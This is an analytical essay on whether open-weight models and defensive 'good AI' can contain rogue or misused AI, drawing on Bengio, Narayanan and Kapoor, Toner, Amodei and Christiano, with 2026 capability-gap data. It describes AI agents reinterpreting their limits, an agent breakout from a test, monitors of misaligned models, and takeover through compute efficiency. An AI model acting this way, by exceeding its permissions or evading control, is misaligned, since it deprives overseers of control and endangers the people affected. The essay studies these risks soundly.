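Suppose a security company runs a defensive AI for forty hospitals. At three in the morning, the AI traces a stolen password to a server in another country. The server belongs to a furniture maker, who doesn't know that a ransom gang is using it. The gang has left a folder open to the internet, and in it the AI finds ransomware that will attack at four. The target is a hospital that is not a client. The AI could get into the server through the same weakness the gang used and delete the ransomware in seconds, but the company has no right to enter the furniture maker's computer. So the AI emails the furniture maker, who is asleep, reports the attack to the police in both countries, and calls the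 hospital, where nobody on the night shift has the authority to disconnect the network. At four the ransomware encrypts the hospital's records.

The defenders had parity, more resources and a loyal AI, and deleting the file would have worked. They lacked only permission.

The rule that stopped them is sensible. The AI might have been mistaken, or the gang might have planted the folder to trick it into damaging an innocent company's machine. If every security company could break into other people's computers on its own judgement, several AIs might end up fighting over the furniture maker's server. Governments can make exceptions. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete attackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. But this came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the attackers had used.

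*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* compares the legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private company can protect its clients but may have few legal options outside their systems. A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its state's territory and only once someone had broken the law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power by legal means such as manipulation. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. The last form is an AI that takes over some functions of the state. Each successive form gives the defender more freedom but also makes it more dangerous if it is disloyal.

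The post also considers whether an AI's owner would consent to others stopping it. If the AI has escaped the owner's control, the owner will probably welcome help. If the owner wants the AI to seize power, or refuses to believe that it might, only the police may have the right to intervene.

The post suggests that LeCun's good AI might not be allowed to stop the bad one, because a private citizen's AI has only the powers of a private citizen.

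Open weights let defenders avoid the refusals of hosted models. According to Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment*, Hugging Face did this in July 2026 by turning to an open model on its own hardware. But having the model doesn't give a defender the right to enter someone else's computer, and that limit matters more when attackers can use open weights too. A provider can close a ransom gang's account without a court order. If the gang runs a downloaded copy on hacked servers, only the servers' owners have a clear right to stop it, and they don't know it is there.

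### Bengio's defensive AI under public control

Yoshua Bengio, one of LeCun's opponents in the Toronto debate, also wants good AI to fight bad AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he recommends regulation, research on making AI safe, and research on countermeasures against rogue AIs, which he calls a Plan B. He argues that regulation will reduce the danger, but that some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners to win a race, and terrorists will ignore the rules. Since a rogue AI may be smarter than people, he thinks people will need help from AI that is also smarter than they are.

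Bengio would have a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies build the defensive AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but no one government would control the laboratories, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs. Their rules would forbid them from using AI for military or economic dominance. A multilateral body would coordinate them, set safety standards, and work with an institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries didn't end up with all the power.

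Bengio wants several laboratories for much the same reason that Altman wanted many AIs. If one of them creates a rogue AI, and all of them have been sharing their progress, that AI will face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. Similarly, if one of the countries stops being a democracy, the others will have comparable AI. He even warns that licensing a few companies and restricting open-source distribution of very powerful systems could give those companies dangerous power.

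LeCun and Bengio agree that defence will need AI and that it is unsafe to let one company or government have the only strong one, but they disagree about publication. LeCun expects openness to keep the defenders ahead through their numbers. Bengio wants the laboratories to keep many of their defensive methods secret, since attackers, including a rogue AI that can read everything on the internet, could design attacks around any they published. He would also keep secret any discoveries that make AI more capable, so that the defenders' AIs are smarter than rogue AIs built from published research.

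LeCun and Bengio also disagree about loyalty. LeCun thinks AIs will be subservient because people will design them that way, but Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee this and wants the labs to find out.

In July 2024 Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replied to the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He found many flaws in it, beginning with the assumption that an AI will behave well if its owner means well. An owner gives an AI a goal and a description of what it mustn't do, but that description is never complete. This causes no trouble if the AI can easily reach the goal without coming near the limits. If it can't, it will tend to look for an interpretation of the limits that lets it proceed, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. For example, a hospital might tell its agent to remove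 intruders from its network without interrupting patient care. This is easy if the intruder is on an office laptop. If the intruder is on the server that runs the pharmacy, the agent may decide that filling prescriptions doesn't count as patient care.

Bengio also objects that a minority of rogue AIs might win, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack that favours it most. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop quietly and release all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people died. He thinks people rarely use such weapons in war mainly because the pathogen might also kill their own side. An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would have no such worry. The rarity of biological warfare is therefore little comfort, though this reasoning holds only if the AI no longer needs people to keep its power stations running.

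In 2024 Bengio thought publishing open models probably still did more good than harm to safety, because academics could study them and the models didn't seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He objected to letting company heads decide when that was no longer true, and thought democratically chosen governments should make that decision. To limit the power of companies that keep their models closed, he proposed including outside interests in their governance and letting trusted researchers examine the code without being able to take it with them.

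He has since worked on what the guards should be. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed starting with AI that isn't an agent, both as a route to safe agents and to monitor misaligned ones. An AI that only judges whether an action is dangerous has less opportunity to betray anyone than one that can act. But a person or another system still has to act on its warning, so the proposal does more to make the guards trustworthy than to make them fast.

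Bengio's plan has its own difficulties. The laboratories would have to keep up with companies that have much more money, and keep their secrets from skilled spies. If they shared their methods freely, they might all end up with the kind of flaws that worried Bostrom. He also wants them to be independent of any government, but they would need a government's authority to enter other people's computers or arrest anyone. He expects them to work closely with national security agencies, which might solve this problem while making them somewhat less independent.

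### Containing a bad AI with ordinary defences

Bengio and Byrnes both assume that a very capable rogue AI would be hard to stop without comparably capable help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough AI will acquire power, so they focus on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from acquiring power.

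They propose methods that engineers already use, none of which require proving that the AI is loyal. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers shut a system down when it crosses a set limit, and other controls make important actions reversible. Simple, reliable AIs can monitor more capable but less reliable ones.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's defences against misuse lie downstream of the AI, at the places where an attacker would have to use its output. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for tricking someone out of a password. Email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences would also protect against a misaligned AI. At the hospital, a stolen password might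 be useless without a physical key, and a backup kept off the network would survive the ransomware. The hospital wouldn't need to find the attacking AI or know whether a person had sent it.

This contradicts Byrnes's premise that ordinary cybersecurity, coordination and resilience won't be enough. If the hospital's own defences can hold, it also matters less whether he is right that people won't trust a good AI with wide powers or that the AI can't enter the furniture maker's server. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them before anyone else finds them.

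The reply works best for risks that build up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, so one that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail early. If a robot steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, its owner will switch it off. They see an AI that deliberately behaves well until it has power as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. But the argument about gradual adoption works much less well when an AI doesn't wait for people to give it power, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026.

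Layers of defence also have to cover every route. Suppose an attack must get past three defences, each of which independently stops 80 per cent of attempts. Only 0.8 per cent of attempts will succeed (0.2³). If an AI can try twenty separate routes, each defended this way, its chance of succeeding on at least one is about 15 per cent (1 − 0.992²⁰). *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* states the extreme case as a "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defences everywhere else don't matter. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether such a domain exists, and biology is the usual candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous supplies.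 Those controls would slow a rogue AI too, unless it could deceive or hire people to get round them.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers might justify restricting what companies can release. They oppose making such restrictions the main defence. They estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting models gives months of protection at most. If a technical breakthrough then made models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it. They note that tools that find software flaws automatically have been better than unaided people for years and are free to download, yet defenders have gained a great deal from them.

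Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that this transition was painless. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, while a restriction on AI companies needs only one decision. This makes it very difficult to rely on their reply now, since a hospital can't defend itself with backups that nobody has paid for.

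Resilience gives advocates of open weights a better argument than the idea of good AIs hunting down bad ones, since it relies on strong defenses and widely available tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish open releases from backups and early-warning systems, which would help however AI develops. They think open releases would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to encourage such releases cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. A government could change competition rules or research funding within a few years, but with open weights it could only stop future releases.

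## Positions that accept open release only under conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to encourage open releases for now and to be ready to change course, but their advice doesn't specify what should prompt the change. People who support openness with conditions disagree about when to restrict it, and few of them propose much that would help after a dangerous model has been released.

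### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather influence the order in which technologies arrive than decide who may have them. He first set out this approach, which he calls defensive acceleration or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, again urged people to speed up technology, but to favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic.

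Buterin thinks these qualities go together. Unchained recounts his example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard for its small states to attack one another or for outsiders to attack them, so power could stay local. He wants technologies that give the same kind of protection. His 2023 essay covered four areas where they might do so, which were physical protection, protection against disease, computer security, and protection against deception. Better air filters in a hospital would slow both flu and an engineered virus. Software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws would resist attacks that rely on those flaws, even from someone with a better AI than the hospital's.

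Buterin accepts the premise of defensive advantage only where somebody has already built the defence. Parity matters less to him than to Zuckerberg, since filters and proofs can work without the defender being smarter than the attacker. But dangerous capabilities may arrive before the filters are in place. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme inspired by his essay, but a few start-ups won't be enough to refit every hospital.

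Buterin went further on superintelligence. Coinlive's summary of his 2025 essay gives two proposals. The first would make users, developers and the companies that offer AI to users liable for harm. The second is a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale computing hardware, cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He would turn to it only if liability proved too weak.

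The soft pause is unusual because it could still have an effect after a dangerous model had been released. It could stop most people from training a successor or running a hundred thousand copies. But Meta suggests running Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers, and the pause would hardly affect a ransom gang with a similar setup.

### Using the months before a capability spreads

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes a common view among people who worry about AI safety, that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, and that there are too many terrorists for the world to let everyone have such AI. She thinks that trying to stop it from spreading is unrealistic and tends towards authoritarian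 methods.

In their Knight Institute essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These limits were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model needs only a computer to run it.

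Toner would rather use the delay before a capability spreads. The first laboratory to reach a capability usually spends a great deal, and others get there later for less. She calls the time between the first demonstration and wide access an adaptation buffer, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as time that society needs to build resilience against misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. It grouped the measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy it. For a hospital, making ransoms harder to collect might help avoid an attack, updating the forgotten server might defend against one, and keeping a backup off the network might remedy the damage.

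A buffer of this kind lasted about five months in 2026. In April Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reported fears that open models would match it within six months. In September an American laboratory judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

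A hospital can install many updates in five months, but it may need years to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues them. The length of the buffer depends on how quickly other developers catch up, which has little to do with how long defenders need. There is no buffer if the first model with a dangerous capability is an open one. Toner's idea therefore suggests that publishers shouldn't release a capability that defenders have had no time to prepare for.

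This approach accepts that attackers will eventually have AI about as good as the defenders' AI. It tries to make defence succeed by then, rather than assuming that it will. After a dangerous release, society would have to rely on whatever defences it had already built.

### Asking what a release adds

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to those that already exist, became the usual test for open models in 2024. Kapoor, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who warns of a danger should first name the threat, then describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of the risk open models add, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions.

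Suppose the threat is an email that tricks a hospital technician into giving away a password. Criminals already write such emails, older models can help them, and the hospital's filter works the same way on all the emails, so a new open model adds little risk. A model that finds an unknown flaw in the hospital's login software and writes a working attack could add much more, because otherwise only specialists could do this. How much more would depend on how quickly the manufacturer could fix the flaw and the hospital would install the fix.

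Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was too limited to measure the marginal risk of open models. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reached a similar view in a report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risk grew, perhaps by limiting access to the weights of some models.

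The test can be applied without accepting or rejecting the premises of the good-AI argument. It sensibly leaves defensive advantage to be measured for each threat. But the result depends on the choice of baseline, as a dispute over two Anthropic models showed in June 2026. The US government had used export controls to restrict the models by the user's nationality, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not enforce such a rule. Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web argues that the same applies to open weights, because a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

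The parallel is partial because GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still refuse requests or close accounts. A criminal's real baseline is what he can get without safeguards, and a dangerous open model becomes part of that baseline once it is released.

### Waiting for the first real harm

Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's openness in 2015, wrote in an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that he was neutral on open weights. He doubts they will last, but he would let governments find that out instead of campaigning for a ban. His reasons are mostly political. He argues from 9/11, Covid and the attack on Hugging Face that the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, so campaigners for an early ban would use up their goodwill and lose anyway. He also thinks advocates of open weights are right that people who own their AI depend less on a few companies.

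He argues in part that harm from misuse will grow in steps. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough for the government to ban everything.

Alexander admits that attempts may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody tries an attack while AI is taking attackers from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If, to use invented numbers, each doubling took four months and there were a 20 per cent chance each year of an attempted attack, the increase would take three years and the chance of no attempt, and so of no warning, would be about 51 per cent (0.8³). Alexander replies that AI will probably make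 attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. The second point is stronger, since criminals hack hospitals all the time. But a government might respond to a wave of hacking with better cybersecurity and leave biology alone.

Alexander's exception is an AI takeover, which he expects to come without warning. He still doesn't oppose open weights now, because he thinks the closed laboratories will reach dangerous AI about six months earlier. If their AIs are trustworthy, those AIs can use that time to warn people and prepare. This is a version of the good-AI argument in which the good AIs are better than the bad ones, and it depends on the good AIs being loyal. Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI, so his exception is mainly a reason to work on the laboratories' own models.

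He would be shocked if the people defending against misuse prevented even a small disaster, though he thinks they deserve the chance to try. He expects the disaster to lead to a ban that would stop American companies from publishing the next model. But the model used to cause the harm would still be on people's computers, and developers abroad could go on publishing. So his plan works only if the first model used to cause serious harm is one that society can live with permanently.

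### Testing every capable model

Dario Amodei stated Anthropic's position on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. He supported open models without dangerous capabilities. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI, which it might never publish. He also worried about misuse and misalignment, where he thought open models might be riskier than closed ones. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

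He proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also proposed that governments require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be safety-tested for hacking, biological weapons and misalignment before release. Models from most start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too.

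The first two measures apply where governments still have some control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Keeping them scarce may also lengthen Toner's buffer, though it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

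Amodei rejected the open letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, an AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years. So he treats defensive advantage as something to test for each kind of attack, and he doesn't think parity between attackers and defenders is enough.

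Testing suits an irreversible decision better than Alexander's waiting does, because it comes before the release. But Amodei doesn't say what result would count as passing, and it is hard to show that a model will stay safe after strangers retrain it. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, but critics told Baptista and Chen that these would be harder to enforce after release, so a serious test would have to remove them first. Amodei hopes that new training methods will help, and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on building models in separable modules. Alexander called Amodei's statement ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's condition could soon exclude the best open models without an explicit ban.

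OpenAI's position is harder to place. Two days before the open letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, without explaining how it would work. OpenAI then signed the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. That is a fair worry about any expensive test. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses it, but a company that publishes a leading model for free would still have to pay for tests without subscription revenue to cover them.

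### What governments have decided

The NTIA report advised the US government to monitor for evidence that might justify restricting open models. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models in the hope that American ones would become standards around the world. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and set no level of risk at which this policy would change.

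After a June 2026 executive order on testing AI models before release, the White House worked out a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempts open ones. Providers can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one, so the framework exempts the models whose release can't be undone. The best defence of this is that closed models usually reach a capability first, so testing them shows what open models will soon be able to do. But those tests can't show whether a particular open model's safeguards work.

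In Washington the dispute has been mostly about Chinese models. In July officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of a ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By mid-October they had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for copying American models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). But an order made public that month banned DeepSeek's models from federal civilian systems. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

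In a joint report on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and then cost billions of dollars to remove. They wrote that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, and that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in hacking. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their remedies include barring the models from government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

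These rules might protect a hospital from hidden flaws in a model it uses, but they would do nothing about a ransom gang that downloads the same model. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies and thought the greater danger was that American developers couldn't compete. He liked the idea of building up American open models, for which the chairmen proposed a national initiative with public computing power. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, had already argued that making safer American open models should be a national priority. American models would reduce dependence on China, but if they are as capable as the Chinese ones, criminals will have more models to choose from.

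For now the White House still backs openness, and it told Reuters on 24 November that its policy was "strong support" for open weights. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that President Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned that month, partly because Trump saw him as the protector of American open models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to such models. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, but their leaders have not yet agreed on how to handle AI.

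China may restrict its own models before the United States does. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on the most advanced ones (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models as hosted services, but developers might need permission to let them download the weights of the most advanced ones. Defenders abroad who rely on Chinese models would keep the ones they have but might not get newer ones.

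The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for an open model that would only stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

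## Can the defenders keep pace with the most dangerous AI?

Toner's adaptation buffer and Alexander's willingness to wait both depend on how long the strongest AI stays with the companies that build it. So does the good-AI argument, because defenders who rely on downloaded models can match an attacker only if the attacker doesn't have a much better model. Several groups measured the gap between open and closed models in 2026.

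### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis found a three-month gap for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

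Epoch AI's test for catching up was generous. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Even that may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

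The most direct evidence on hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others that usually need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

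The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack unaided on simulated company networks. Taking over one network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with February's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with a model nearly seven months older than itself. Based on both kinds of test, the institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

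Nobody defended the simulated networks, and the institute didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models. It also cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. A US government test broadly matched the British result. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and about equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

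By October the gap in hacking looked no narrower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind the leader. GLM-5.3 reportedly took five months to match Mythos Preview at building attacks. These figures can both be right, because a model can match the leader at one skill and still trail it on average. An attacker needs a model to be good only at the skill his attack requires.

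All of these studies compare released models. If an AI went rogue while a lab was still testing it, a hospital defending itself with an open model would be behind by the published lag plus the months the lab had kept that AI in-house.

### Seven weeks at the top

The lead among closed models changes often. Epoch AI tracked which released model had the highest ECI score on each day after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leaders up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

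So far this looks more like the world Hanson expected than the one Yudkowsky feared, and it gives some support to Zuckerberg's hope that several leading laboratories will check one another. But counting changes of leader makes the race look more open than it is, because any higher score counts as a change, even if the difference is well inside the margin of error. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, scores rise by less than two points in seven weeks, while Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for GPT-5.5 spans about ten.

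The count is also of models, so a company can replace its own leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 displaced it, and together the two models kept OpenAI in first place for more than six months. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the front since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A few American companies can therefore be close rivals while everyone else is some way behind them.

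### Protection that comes from closed models

These figures are a problem for advocates of open weights. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a defender using the best closed model has better AI than an attacker who can only use open ones. People are therefore protected today partly because some models are closed.

Some defenders have used the head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, used Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs before the public had access to it. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but the total doesn't show how many, or how many hospitals had installed the fixes by the time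 open models caught up.

LeCun predicted that the bad guys would always trail behind, and at present many of them do. He expected openness to cause this by speeding up the good guys, but the measured lag comes from companies keeping their best models to themselves.

Advocates of open models can fairly answer that companies choose which defenders get the head start, probably leaving out small hospitals, and that a criminal who jailbreaks a hosted model doesn't have to wait. These are good reasons to want capable open models eventually, but weaker reasons to want them immediately, because the delay helps most when defenders can use it to fix vulnerabilities.

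Defenders might also make up for worse AI by running more of it, but the UK institute's cost figures make this harder to count on. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, a gang could make about 12 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. On tasks that V4-Pro and the closed model it matched both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and the closed model cost $12.50.

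Defenders can buy the cheap model too, so its low price doesn't by itself favour attackers. But a small budget now pays for many attempts, which makes a defender's larger budget less of an advantage on problems a cheap model can solve. On harder problems, money may not help either side, since even 840 attempts will fail if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### Copying a rival's strategy

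The most careful statement of why resources should decide the outcome is *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) that is not about open weights. It considers a world in which people share power with some unaligned AIs. Christiano assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". For example, if the AI can buy data centres, the people can too. An AI that starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources should then end up with about 1 per cent of the influence, and people who hold the other 99 per cent should keep roughly what they have.

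The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if he were second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

The world is more complicated than noughts and crosses, and Christiano assumed the claim for the sake of argument. In the comments, another researcher, Wei Dai, suggested that it was better understood as a goal that people should try to bring about. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name.

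He saw several ways it could fail. People can copy an AI's strategy only if they have AIs of similar ability that work for them, so they first have to solve alignment. Even then, many owners may not bother to use the solution, and whatever values their AIs end up with will gain influence. He was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", which would shrink the 99 per cent without any theft or attack. A hospital group that let an untested agent run its finances would be doing this on a small scale.

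People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. An owner who spends her income on holidays will lose ground to an AI that reinvests everything. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage and leave the competition much the same afterwards. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

Dai's more serious objection is that an AI that defers to its owner will respect the owner's mistakes, while an unaligned rival has no owner to hold it back. One common mistake is to reject a good strategy because it is too subtle to follow. Christiano answered that owners wouldn't give orders as narrow as "start a car company". They would tell the AI to gather resources they could use later and to make sure they stayed in control, and let it choose the method. This would let the AI compete, but owners would have to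 trust an AI whose plans they can't evaluate, which Byrnes thinks prudent people won't do.

Some strategies are also not worth copying. If an AI released the kind of biological weapon that worries Bengio, people who responded by releasing another would only add to the deaths. The assumption fits a contest for investment and customers much better than a contest in which one side can destroy what the other depends on.

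### When 1 per cent of the computers is half the power

Christiano's assumption protects people if they hold most of the resources, but whoever owns most of the world's computers may not use computing power most efficiently. Zuckerberg concedes this in his August 2026 essay for Meta, where he writes that an AI working on its own efficiency could theoretically find ways to get "100x or more intelligence" out of each gigawatt.

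Suppose the self-improving AI has a share *f* of the world's computing power and gets *m* times as much from each computer as everybody else does. Its effective computing power is *fm* and everybody else's is 1 − *f*, so its effective share is *fm*/(*fm* + 1 − *f*).

| Share of the world's computers (*f*) | Effective share if *m* = 10 | Effective share if *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
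| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

With a hundredfold gain, 1 per cent of the computers is enough to match the rest of the world.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for people to direct "the significant majority of intelligence" towards their own goals. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies would together build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still commit most of it to individuals. But having most of the computers would not necessarily give people most of the intelligence. If the companies gave people 90 per cent of the computers and self-improving AI the other 10, the table shows that AI with a hundredfold gain would have 92 per cent of the effective total. To leave people with even half, the companies would have to hold self-improving AI to about 1 per cent of the computers. Zuckerberg himself says that a laboratory which doesn't devote substantial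 computing power to self-improvement will fall behind.

The remedy could work if the gains spread. The formula depends on the advantage over everybody else, so if the companies put each discovery into the models that serve the public, *m* falls back towards 1 and people keep their 90 per cent. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy AI innovations within months. The remedy relies on the AI handing over everything it finds, and on nobody keeping the best discoveries private. He also hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time and that their AIs will check each other, but admits there may be no way to count on those AIs being benevolent.

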